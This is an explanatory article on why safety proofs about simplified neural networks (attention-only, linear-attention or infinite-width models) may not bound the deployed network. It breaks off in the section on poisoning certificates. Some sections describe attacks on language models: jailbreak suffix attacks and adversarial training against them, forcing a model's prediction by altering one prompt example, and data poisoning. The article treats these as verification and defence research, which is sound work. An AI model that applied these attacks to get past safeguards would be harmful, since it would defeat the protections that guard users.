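# When simplifying assumptions in toy models make safety guarantees bound the wrong quantity

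## What a proof about a simplified network covers

A safety guarantee for a neural network is a claim, backed by a proof or a calculation, that the network's behaviour stays within some limit, such as that no small change to an image alters the label the network gives it, or that its error rate on new data stays under 5%. Researchers call the proof a *certificate* when it holds for a given network over a stated set of inputs or training sets. Most proof techniques fail on modern networks, so researchers often prove the result for a *simplified network* instead. To simplify a network, they drop a component, hold it constant, replace a curve with a straight line, let the number of neurons grow without limit, or treat the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact. The *deployed network* is the one that runs in practice, with all its components and its real arithmetic. The *transfer gap* is the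 difference between the two networks in the quantity the guarantee is about.

The gap between the simplified network and the full one may be negligible, or it may be large enough to void the guarantee for the full network if the simplification leaves out whatever produces the behaviour of interest. A theorem about the simplified network cannot determine which is the case, so a measurement or a second proof is needed.

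### The parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This vector starts the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer the stream is simply the sum of the initial vector and everything the layers have added. A final matrix converts it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Given scores s₁, …, sₙ, softmax returns the weights

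softmax(s)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

which are positive and sum to one.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that work in parallel. In the notation of *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a head multiplies the vector xᵢ at position i by three matrices to obtain a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The score between positions i and j is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors. In a language model, position i has access only to itself and earlier positions. Softmax over those scores yields the *attention pattern* Aᵢⱼ, the weights that determine how much position i reads from each position j. The head sums the values with these weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream.

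*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) regrouped these matrices into two products, and later work adopted this grouping. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K, called the *QK circuit*, which determines which positions the head attends to. The product W_O W_V, called the *OV circuit*, determines what the head copies from those positions.

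MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. A textbook MLP layer computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) sets negative numbers to zero. Current models tend to use gated variants. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

The last part is *layer normalization*, which rescales each residual stream vector by its own spread before a layer reads it. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) gives the formula as

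LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, γ and β are learned vectors, ε is a small constant, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Most of this is harmless to an analyst. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ amount to one fixed matrix L, so that, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) sets out, the whole step equals (1/σ(x))·Lx + β. Only the division by σ is nonlinear, but it has large effects. If γ is one and β and ε are zero, the vector (0.01, −0.01) comes out as (1, −1), and so does (100, −100). A faint signal and a strong one leave the step identical. Yang and colleagues exploit this in their hand-built transformers to amplify small signals, so a proof that leaves layer normalization out may be leaving out a working part.

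### The attention-only transformer and four other simplifications

Elhage and colleagues wanted to work out a transformer's algorithm from its weights alone. They started with networks that had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, when GPT-3 had 96 of each. They called leaving out the MLP layers a "very dramatic simplification" of the architecture and listed their lack of progress on those layers as a major weakness of the work.

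Elhage and colleagues also made smaller changes. Leaving out the bias terms loses no generality, because a network without biases can reproduce them through an extra dimension that always equals one. Layer normalization is an intermediate case. The trained models had it, but the equations folded everything except the division by σ into neighbouring weights and treated the remaining factor as a variable scaling. Omitting the MLP layers has no such justification, because no rewriting of attention weights recovers what those layers compute. The results are therefore exact or nearly exact for the small models, but were a hypothesis for GPT-3. There is evidence for part of that hypothesis. The two-layer models contained *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, and Elhage and colleagues report finding many such heads, built in the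 same way, in large models.

Theorists have continued to study attention-only transformers. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theorists for removing positional information or the residual stream and for training with some weights frozen. They warn that these simplifications raise doubts about whether the insights apply to practical language models. Their own theorem restores those parts, but its transformer still has no MLP layers or layer normalization, and it covers only the early steps of training. They compared the theorem's predictions with a practical language model and found a correlation, which is some evidence about how well the theorem applies to such models.

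Removing a component is the first of five simplifications that recur in this literature. Proofs that a small attention-only transformer finds the largest of K numbers use this simplification.

*Freezing* means recording a component's value on one input and treating it as a constant while other things vary. Elhage and colleagues introduced it as a thought experiment in which the network runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns forced into place. This makes the logits of an attention-only network a linear function of the tokens, which is far easier to interpret. Some methods for explaining a model's output fix attention patterns in the same way. But the recorded patterns can be wrong when the input changes. Suppose a head reads from two positions with values 10 and 0 and equal scores, so that it outputs 5. If an edit to the text raises the first score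 by 2.2 and leaves the values unchanged, the real head gives the first position a weight of 0.9 and outputs 9, while the frozen head still outputs 5.

*Linearization* replaces a function with its first-order (straight-line) approximation around one point. Researchers apply it to single components and to training, for example to estimate how a model would have turned out without one of its training examples.

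In the infinite-width limit, the number of neurons in each layer grows without bound. Under suitable scaling, the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, then describes all of training, and the network's internal representations do not change as it learns.

The fifth simplification, exact arithmetic, is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the network's diagram. Computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in standard double precision with rounding downwards, which comes to 0 when worked from left to right but 1 when the subtraction is done first. A proof over the real numbers covers only the answer 1, but the order in which a deployed network adds its terms depends on the hardware and software and may vary from run to run.

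### From the simplified network to the deployed one

Let g be the simplified network, f the deployed one, and S the quantity of interest, such as an error rate. The proof establishes S(g) ≤ B, but we want to bound S(f). Without further information about how S(f) relates to S(g), the proof doesn't do that. It implies only that S(f) ≤ B + |S(f) − S(g)|, where |S(f) − S(g)| is the transfer gap.

When S is a probability of failure, the gap has a convenient ceiling. Take any input on which f fails. Either g gives the same output there, in which case g fails too, or g gives a different output. Every failure of f therefore lies among the failures of g or among the disagreements between the two networks, and so

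P(f fails) ≤ P(g fails) + P(f and g disagree),

with all three probabilities taken over the same distribution of inputs.

Suppose a proof shows that the simplified network g fails on at most one input in a million, and that g and the deployed network f disagree on 0.1% of test inputs. The bound for f is then 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. This is a thousand times weaker than the bound for g, and almost all of it comes from the measured disagreement. Proving a bound of one in a billion for g would still leave the total at about one in a thousand. A guarantee near one in a million for f requires disagreement to be about that rare. Establishing a disagreement rate below one in a million with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million random inputs without a single disagreement.

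Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, turned this argument into a practical method. They train a simple surrogate network for which tight bounds on the error rate exist, then measure how often it and the target network predict different labels on fresh data, which can be unlabeled. To bound the target network's error rate, they add a statistically safe upper estimate of the disagreement rate to the surrogate's bound. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one surrogate had a certified error rate of at most 20.15%, and the bound for the target network, a standard image classifier, was 35.06%. On the easier handwritten digits of MNIST, the two bounds were 2.45% and 3.45%.

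The target had a lower test error on CIFAR-10 than the surrogate (5.84% against 14.95%) but received a worse guarantee. The inequality counts every disagreement as an error by f, including the many cases where f is right and g is wrong. This is a weakness of the method, though it makes the bound too high rather than too low.

### Substitution and sound relaxation

A proof about a simplified network also covers the original if the simplification is a *sound relaxation*, which replaces a component with bounds that provably contain its true output. A *substitution* replaces the component with a different function, so extending the proof to the original requires measuring how much the two networks disagree.

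A single ReLU can show why a proof about a simplified network may not hold for the original. Suppose the input z ranges from −1 to 3, and someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. This is false, since ReLU(3) = 3. But if they replace ReLU with its tangent line at z = −0.5, where ReLU is flat, the simplified network outputs 0 for every z. They can then validly prove that the simplified network's output never exceeds 1, but the proof doesn't bound the original's output.

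A relaxation puts two lines around the curve. When z lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) gives them as

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Here the upper line is 3(z + 1)/4, which reaches 3 at z = 3. The method can conclude only that the output is at most 3, so it correctly fails to prove the false claim. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) defines such bounds as sound if they hold whenever the inputs stay inside the assumed limits. That condition matters because the upper line drops below the true curve once z exceeds 3.

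*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shrinks a network by merging neurons that behave alike and adding to the next layer an interval wide enough to hold whatever the merged neurons could have contributed. The smaller network then outputs a set of values that contains the original network's output. The method requires one proof that the smaller network never reaches an unsafe output and another that this implies the same for the original. An unsafe output in the smaller network doesn't prove that the original is unsafe, since the extra width of the intervals may have caused it. The procedure then makes the smaller network more precise and tries again.

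Relaxation can make a bound loose. A network that outputs z − ReLU(z) over the same range has a true maximum of 0. With α = 0, the lower line gives a ceiling of 3, which is correct but useless. With α = 1, the ceiling drops to 0 and the bound is exact. More effort can tighten a loose bound in this way, but it can't fix a bound on the wrong quantity, because tightening a bound doesn't change which quantity it applies to.

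The CIFAR-10 experiment includes a bound for each network. A traditional method based on the size of the network's weights, applied directly to the target network, bounded its error rate at 3.8 × 10²¹ percent. This bound is valid but carries no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The surrogate's bound of 20.15% is informative, and a reader who saw only the two numbers would prefer it. However, it applies to the target network only when combined with the disagreement term.

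### The wrong function, the wrong inputs, the wrong statistic

A correct result can miss its target in three ways, and a single result can manage more than one of them.

A proof about a simplified network may not cover the original, though later work can sometimes extend it. The best-documented case comes from the theory of why large networks perform well on new data. In 2018 Arora and colleagues showed that trained networks can be compressed and that the compressed versions have good error bounds. As Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues point out in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021), this was a guarantee "only of the compressed nets", while the question was about the originals. Grønlund and colleagues extended the bounds to the original networks about three years after the 2018 result. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) takes a similar approach. Simpler networks can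 imitate a large one with hardly any change in output, while their error bounds are about ten billion times smaller. The paper uses the better bound to derive one for the original by accounting for the distance between the two networks.

A result about a simplified network can also hold on sampled inputs but fail on nearby ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) studied circuits in image classifiers. A circuit is a simplified network that keeps a subset of the original's components, holds the rest at constant values, and still reproduces the original's behaviour on some task. The usual test compares the circuit and the network on sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues checked whether circuits that pass this test stay close to the network throughout the continuous region around the samples, where each pixel may shift slightly. On CIFAR-10, 46.5% did, compared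 with 9.5% on TaxiNet, a dataset from aircraft taxiing. When they instead required a proof of agreement over the whole region, every circuit passed by construction, and the circuits were only a little larger (about 19 components against 16 on CIFAR-10). However, the search took nearly 50 minutes per circuit instead of a fraction of a second, on networks far smaller than a language model.

Finally, a result can concern the wrong statistic, most often an average when the guarantee requires a maximum. A worst-case guarantee holds only if no input in some set causes a failure, and a low average disagreement between f and g cannot rule out such an input. If f and g differ on 0.1% of inputs, f may fail on all of them, and an attacker who can search for those inputs could succeed every time while the average disagreement stays at 0.1%. Extending a worst-case bound from g to f requires a bound on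 the largest difference between them over the whole set of inputs.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how far a circuit's maximum error can exceed its average. The paper tests three published circuits from small language models on a million pairs of inputs each, where the second input in a pair supplies the values for the components outside the circuit. It measures error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. One circuit completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a ring to" with the right name. Its mean divergence was 5.15 and its maximum was 14.64. The worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, possibly because components outside the circuit become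 active in those contexts.

The mean is itself far from zero, which complicates the comparison. Part of the reason may be that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired inputs more freely than the circuit's original evaluation did. The true maximum may also be higher than 14.64, which is only the largest value in a sample. Not every circuit did badly. One that completes phrases such as "the war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year had a maximum of 5.31. In its ten worst cases, its most likely completion was still the same as the full model's.

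## Theorems about small transformers and attention without softmax

A theorem about a toy transformer applies directly to that network, though few people may care how the network behaves. If the toy stands in for a larger language model, the theorem's relevance to that model depends on what the toy leaves out.

### Proving the accuracy of a trained network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. The task, Max-of-4, is to read four integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, vectors of length 32, and no MLP layer or layer normalization. In an example from the slides for a talk on the project, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, the input is 40, 62, 3, 0, and the network gives 62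 a logit of 32.6 and 61 a logit of 16.8. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 0.9992.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. Max-of-4 has 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, so this brute-force proof is feasible. It takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. The method quickly becomes infeasible as networks grow, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token inputs. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for *compact proofs*, which reach a bound in far fewer operations by using knowledge of how the network works. That knowledge came from mechanistic interpretability, the practice of working out a network's algorithm from its weights.

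They began by splitting the network into paths, as Elhage and colleagues had done:

logits = softmax(QK scores) · (OV output) + direct path.

The direct path is the contribution of the last token's own vector, which bypasses the attention head. Gross and colleagues split the QK and OV circuits further into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. The model finds the maximum mainly through the token part of the QK circuit. When a number goes up by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4. The OV circuit then copies whatever the head attends to. The direct path and the position parts contribute very little, and setting the position part of the QK circuit to zero changed the average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

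The hardest inputs for this algorithm are those where the other numbers are just below the maximum. If the input is 62 and three copies of 61, the factor of 3.4 gives 62 only about 53% of the attention.

Gross and colleagues' *cubic proof* uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. To cover the input 62, 40, 3, 17, the proof checks simpler sequences that keep the maximum (62) and the last token (17) and fill the other places with at most one other number from the input, such as 62, 40, 40, 17 and 62, 3, 3, 17. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, because mixing the fillers can only produce a result in between. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power. The proof also assumes the worst ordering of the tokens, which reduces the number of cases further.

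The cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 0.9531 in about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly inputs that the network gets right but the proof can't certify. A single failure on a simpler sequence disqualifies every input whose certification relies on that sequence.

### Pessimal ablation

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by *ablation*, overwriting the parts of the network that the explanation ignores, usually with zeros or average values. If the network still performs well, those parts probably didn't matter, at least for the inputs and replacement values that the researchers tried. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as *pessimal ablation*, which sets every unexplained part to the value that hurts performance most. Unlike ordinary ablation, which is a substitution, this is a sound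 relaxation, because the true values cannot hurt performance more than the worst ones. The accuracy that remains is therefore a lower bound on the original network's accuracy.

The *sub-cubic proofs* take this idea further. The cubic proof combines the direct path for each possible last token with the OV output for each possible maximum. A sub-cubic proof finds the most harmful direct-path contribution once and assumes it everywhere. It also groups all numbers well below the maximum and assumes that the head copies the most harmful of them. The best sub-cubic proof certified an accuracy of about 70% in about 2²¹ operations, while the networks' actual accuracy was 99.92%.

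Much of the loss comes from assuming worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of the network contributes −10 when a certain token is present, another contributes +10, and both contribute 0 otherwise. The sum is always 0, but adding the worst value of each part gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the predictable portion of one term into the other before taking the worst case, which gives the correct answer of 0 in this example. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound fell from 0.70 to 0.35.

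Other proofs replace a large matrix with a simple approximation and bound the remainder. This works well for the token part of the QK circuit, where one pattern (larger numbers get more attention) is about 620 times stronger than the next. For the direct path, a careful bound on the remainder gave a certified accuracy of 0.633, while a crude bound based only on the remainder's overall size gave 0.0000034, which guarantees correct answers on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The direct path has almost no effect on the real networks, so the drop is entirely due to the proof's crude bound.

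### How errors compound

The token part of the QK circuit is a product of four matrices. Approximating this product with its strongest pattern leaves only a small error, but computing the product takes a lot of compute. A shorter proof would approximate each matrix separately and then bound the combined error. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

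A rough calculation shows how far a worst-case bound can exceed the typical size. Each entry in a product of two 32-by-32 matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If each term is randomly 1 or −1, the size of the sum is typically around √32, or 5.7. If nothing is known about the signs, a proof has to allow for 32. With four such matrices, the typical size is about 181 and the worst case is 32,768. The gap would grow with every layer, and a deep network has far more than four matrices in a row.

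Gross and colleagues speculate that the reason errors in real networks don't combine in the worst possible way often has no short explanation. If so, researchers may be unable to write compact worst-case proofs for large models even when they understand the main algorithm. Gross and colleagues suggest using heuristic guarantees about the typical case instead, which would avoid this problem but would not hold against an attacker who looks for atypical cases.

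Some evidence suggests that better explanations give better bounds. Sub-cubic proofs that keep only the QK circuit's strongest pattern certified higher accuracy for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for about 41% of the variation between networks. Loose bounds can therefore mean that an explanation has missed something, although they can also come from crude handling of the errors.

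### Extensions to MLP layers

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP layer. Their transformers add two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means returning the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The architecture fixes every attention weight at one half, so the MLP layer of 512 neurons has to do the nonlinear part of the calculation. Most neurons respond almost entirely to a wave of one frequency, each with its own offset φ, and the offsets spread roughly evenly around the circle. Summing over the neurons then resembles adding up thin rectangles under a curve, and the total approximates an integral:

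∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, k is the frequency and c is a candidate answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

The integral describes a network with infinitely many neurons. It is useful for a proof because Yip and colleagues also bounded the difference between the integral and the finite sum, using the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. They computed this bound without running the layer on every input, and it was tight enough to be informative. The bound applies to the MLP layer's output rather than the accuracy of the whole network, and the formula for the logits leaves out a small contribution that bypasses the layer.

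Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained accuracy bounds for networks with one hidden ReLU layer and no attention. In their main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and has to return the result of applying one after the other. Their program turns an explanation of the network into an idealized version of it. For each input, it then computes the correct answer's lead over the other answers in the idealized network and bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ. If the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must be correct on that input. The proof therefore accounts for the transfer gap between the idealized and the real network.

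This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations of the same kind of network, and Wu and colleagues could not get useful bounds from either alone. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite that conflict as an example of how interpretability lacks agreed criteria for choosing between explanations, and rate compact proofs as a promising remedy. Jaburi co-wrote both papers, so the assessment isn't independent.

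None of these networks contains layer normalization, which Gross and colleagues left to future work. Gross and colleagues discuss in an appendix how rounding makes computer arithmetic differ from real-number arithmetic, while Wu and colleagues set the difference aside.

### Linear attention as a stand-in

Other researchers study toys in order to learn about language models, often with a safety question in mind. Many want to explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Softmax makes this hard to analyse because every attention weight depends on every score. The usual remedy is *linear attention*, which drops the softmax and uses the raw scores, divided by the number of examples, as weights. (The same name also refers to a family of faster architectures that replace softmax with other functions.)

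Without softmax, attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one, and raising one token's score does not lower the other tokens' weights. Removing softmax also makes the mathematics simple enough that theorists can solve for the parameters that training produces.

The standard task is linear regression. Each prompt contains example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a rule yᵢ = w·xᵢ, with a new random w for every prompt, and a query x for which the model has to predict y. Earlier work had shown that a one-layer linear-attention model trained on such prompts learns to make the prediction

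ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x,

where M is the number of examples and W is a learned matrix. This is equivalent to a single step of gradient descent on the examples.

### Altering one example in the prompt

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) used this formula to study *hijacking*, in which an attacker alters part of a prompt to force a particular output. Their theorem covers a single layer of linear attention, trained with infinitesimally small steps on unlimited noiseless regression tasks from a specific starting point. An attacker who can replace one example in this model's prompt can force any prediction with probability 1. The attacker needs to choose only the example's x or only its y, and the result holds at every moment of training.

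The proof is short. Each example adds a term of unlimited size to the sum, so the attacker can reach the target by solving a simple equation for one adjustable term. Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the learned algorithm, which cannot detect and discard outliers. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for linear regression, has a similar flaw.

They then tested transformers in the style of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, trained on the same regression task with 40 examples per prompt. These models have softmax, several layers, MLP layers and layer normalization. An automated search found successful attacks on these models too, so the theorem's general conclusion held. Changing the x of a single example was usually enough.

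Two specific predictions did not hold for the GPT-2-style models. In the linear model, changing a single y is always enough, but in the GPT-2-style models a successful attack through the y values generally required changing several. The attacks that Anwar and colleagues derived from the theorem's formulas worked almost perfectly on linear-attention models trained in the ordinary way. On GPT-2-style models of every depth tested, they made the predictions worse but did not produce the output the attacker wanted.

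The result for single y values is weaker evidence than it looks. Anwar and colleagues ran the same kind of search against ordinary least squares, and it also did much worse when changing a single y than a single x. But the least-squares prediction is linear in each y, so a large enough change to one y can generally force any output. The search had a fixed budget, which may have caused it to miss attacks on the transformers as well.

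The failure of the derived attacks is more informative, since it shows that the linear model's formula does not describe what the larger models compute. It doesn't show that softmax is the reason, because the GPT-2-style models also differ from the linear one in depth and prompt format, among other things, and the experiments did not vary these one at a time. Attacks transferred poorly even between large GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random starting point. They transferred readily between the smaller models, with three or six layers, but those models were still not vulnerable to the targeted attacks from the linear theory.

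### Short training against long attacks

Anwar and colleagues used their theorem to warn of a weakness. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead used linear attention to argue for a defence, so an error in the toy model could leave a real system exposed. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. In a suffix attack, the attacker appends a string of tokens to such a request, and longer strings tend to work better. Developers can defend a model by training it to refuse attacked prompts, which is called *adversarial training*. Generating long suffixes for this training takes a lot of compute, so Fu and colleagues asked how well training on short ones protects against long ones.

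In their theoretical version, a prompt contains N ordinary regression examples followed by M examples whose x values an attacker can shift by a limited amount. The model trains against M_train such examples and later faces M_test of them. Fu and colleagues could not solve the training problem exactly, because it contains the attacker's own optimization. They replaced the training loss with a simpler formula that is never smaller than the true loss, and solved that instead. They also assumed that the number of altered examples is at most proportional to N and that the permitted shift grows with the square root of the dimension d. Under these conditions, the trained model's error under attack is at most of the order of

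d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴.

The last term depends on the two lengths only through (√M_test / M_train)⁴. If the attack is 100 times longer, training on examples 10 times longer keeps that term the same. From this, Fu and colleagues concluded that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M.

We can learn little from the bound about how robust the model is, even within the toy setting. Let T be the sum of the variances of the entries of x. A model that ignored the prompt and always answered 0 would have an expected error of T/2 under the paper's measure. The theorem shows how an upper bound on the error changes with the two lengths, but that bound is never below 2T, four times the error of the model that always answers 0.

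Fu and colleagues trained five open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack used the same method as training, its success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. The correlation was above 0.7 for all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate by at least 30%, even against 120-token suffixes. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with about 20 hours for training on 50-token suffixes.

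Against two other suffix methods, the relationship appeared in some models but not in others. For Llama-3-8B, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.0. Two more suffix methods almost never succeeded after adversarial training, which left little variation to explain. Fu and colleagues also tested an attack that rewrites the whole request instead of adding a suffix. Its success rate against one model fell from 84% to about 50%, but longer training suffixes did not reduce it further.

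The practical advice held up reasonably well for the kind of attack used in training. The square root has less support. Success rates rise with longer attacks and fall with longer training suffixes, so they would correlate with many formulas that do the same, including the plain ratio M_test / M_train. A sharper test would compare models that the theory predicts are equally robust, such as one trained on 5-token suffixes and attacked with 25 tokens, and one trained on 10-token suffixes and attacked with 100.

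### A task that linear attention cannot learn

Fu and colleagues justify using linear attention by citing earlier experiments in which it shared properties with ordinary attention. But whether the two behave alike depends on the task, and theorists have shown that they differ on one simple task.

*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduced a task in which the answer depends on a single token whose position changes between inputs. The model has to find that token and read a value from it. The paper proved that a simplified nonlinear attention layer approaches the best possible accuracy on this task. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) then compared softmax directly with linear attention.

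In one version of the task, every token is a random vector, and the relevant token is the one that points furthest in a hidden direction. Duranthon and colleagues measured the average squared error on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Softmax attention can reach an error of 0 for every sequence length L, because it can put practically all its weight on the highest-scoring token. The lowest error they found for linear attention is

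1 − (1 + f(L)²)/L,

where f(L) is the expected maximum of L independent standard normal variables. This gives about 0.34 for 2 tokens, 0.66 for 10, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. In a long sequence, the best linear attention is hardly better than no model at all.

In another version, the relevant token carries an extra signal of strength ν in the hidden direction. Linear attention can succeed if the signal is strong enough, but its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ν, while softmax's error shrinks exponentially. With 10 tokens and ν = 100, the formula for linear attention gives an error of 0.09.

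Duranthon and colleagues also tried functions with only some of softmax's properties, and found that both the normalization and the exponential seem to matter. A function that acts on each score separately, without making the weights sum to one, did worse when the sequence length varied. One that normalizes the weights but grows more slowly than an exponential fell further behind softmax as sequences became longer.

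The claim that linear attention cannot solve the task rests on a formula that gives the lowest error only among models that keep the direction used for finding the token separate from the direction used for reading it. Duranthon and colleagues argue that training leads to such models, and they proved that the minimum is also a local minimum among all models of this kind. They did not fully prove where training ends up, leaving that to future work. Their attention layer also has no learned queries. With limited training data, softmax is no longer optimal, but it still had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested. The limited-data analysis uses a standard but non-rigorous method from statistical physics.

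Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, studied the detection of a weak signal in a few tokens of a long sequence of length L. They proved that a softmax attention layer can do this perfectly when the signal's strength grows like log L, whereas linear classifiers need it to grow like √L. For 10,000 tokens, log L is about 9 and √L is 100. Because the linear classifiers have no attention at all, the comparison supports the value of selecting tokens in general rather than of softmax in particular.

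The same difference seems to appear in language models. Duranthon and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and colleagues (2024) on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models that used alternatives to softmax attention did about as well as softmax models on general language tests but were consistently worse at retrieving a fact from a long text.

### Consequences for theorems that drop the softmax

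Linear attention can be a reasonable substitute for softmax attention when the answer depends on an average over many tokens, as in the regression task, but it is a poor one when the answer depends on picking out a few. Many safety questions are of the second kind. A jailbreak suffix or a single altered example is a small part of a long prompt, and its effect depends on how much attention the model gives it.

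A bound for linear attention is neither an upper nor a lower bound for softmax attention, because the error can go in either direction. Suppose an attacker controls one of 100 tokens and the other 99 have a score of 0. If the attacker's token has a score of 10, softmax gives it a weight of 0.996. A linear version that gives a token with score s a weight of (1 + s)/100 assigns it only 0.11, so a proof based on linear attention would understate the danger. If the model has learned to give the suspicious token a score of −10, softmax gives it almost no weight, but the linear version gives it −0.09. If the score is 200, the linear weight is 2.01, while a softmax weight can never exceed 1.

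Anwar et al. and Fu et al. both tested their conclusions on softmax models. The theorems guided the tests, but what is known about softmax models comes from the tests. Neither paper bounds how far the softmax and linear outputs can differ under attack, so the theorems do not extend to the softmax models.

Some analyses keep the softmax and simplify something else. Duranthon and colleagues chose a task with enough structure to solve. Im and colleagues limited their theorem to early training, when a few statistics of the text, such as how often one word follows another, almost completely determine the weights. In their experiments on an attention-only model, the learned weights continued to match the predicted formulas after the period the theorem covers.

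## Robustness certificates from infinitely wide networks

In a *data poisoning* attack, someone changes training examples or their labels so that the network makes mistakes after training. A certificate against poisoning is a proof that no permitted change to the data would alter a given prediction. The proof must cover every network that training could produce from the altered data, and nobody knows how to describe all those training runs exactly for an ordinary, finite-width network. Several recent certificates avoid this problem by treating the network as infinitely wide, because training then has a simple exact description.

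### From a wide network to a kernel

Let f_θ(x) be the network's output on input x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the random weights it starts with. Near θ₀, a first-order expansion gives

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ ∇f_θ₀(x),

where the gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The right-hand side is a straight line in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x.

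Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the output on x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ and their labels yᵢ. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a weight update that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. This equation holds for any network, but K normally changes as the weights move. If K stayed constant, the equation would be linear and have an exact solution.

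Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study a two-layer network that makes it easy to see why K stays constant:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ ReLU(wₛ·x).

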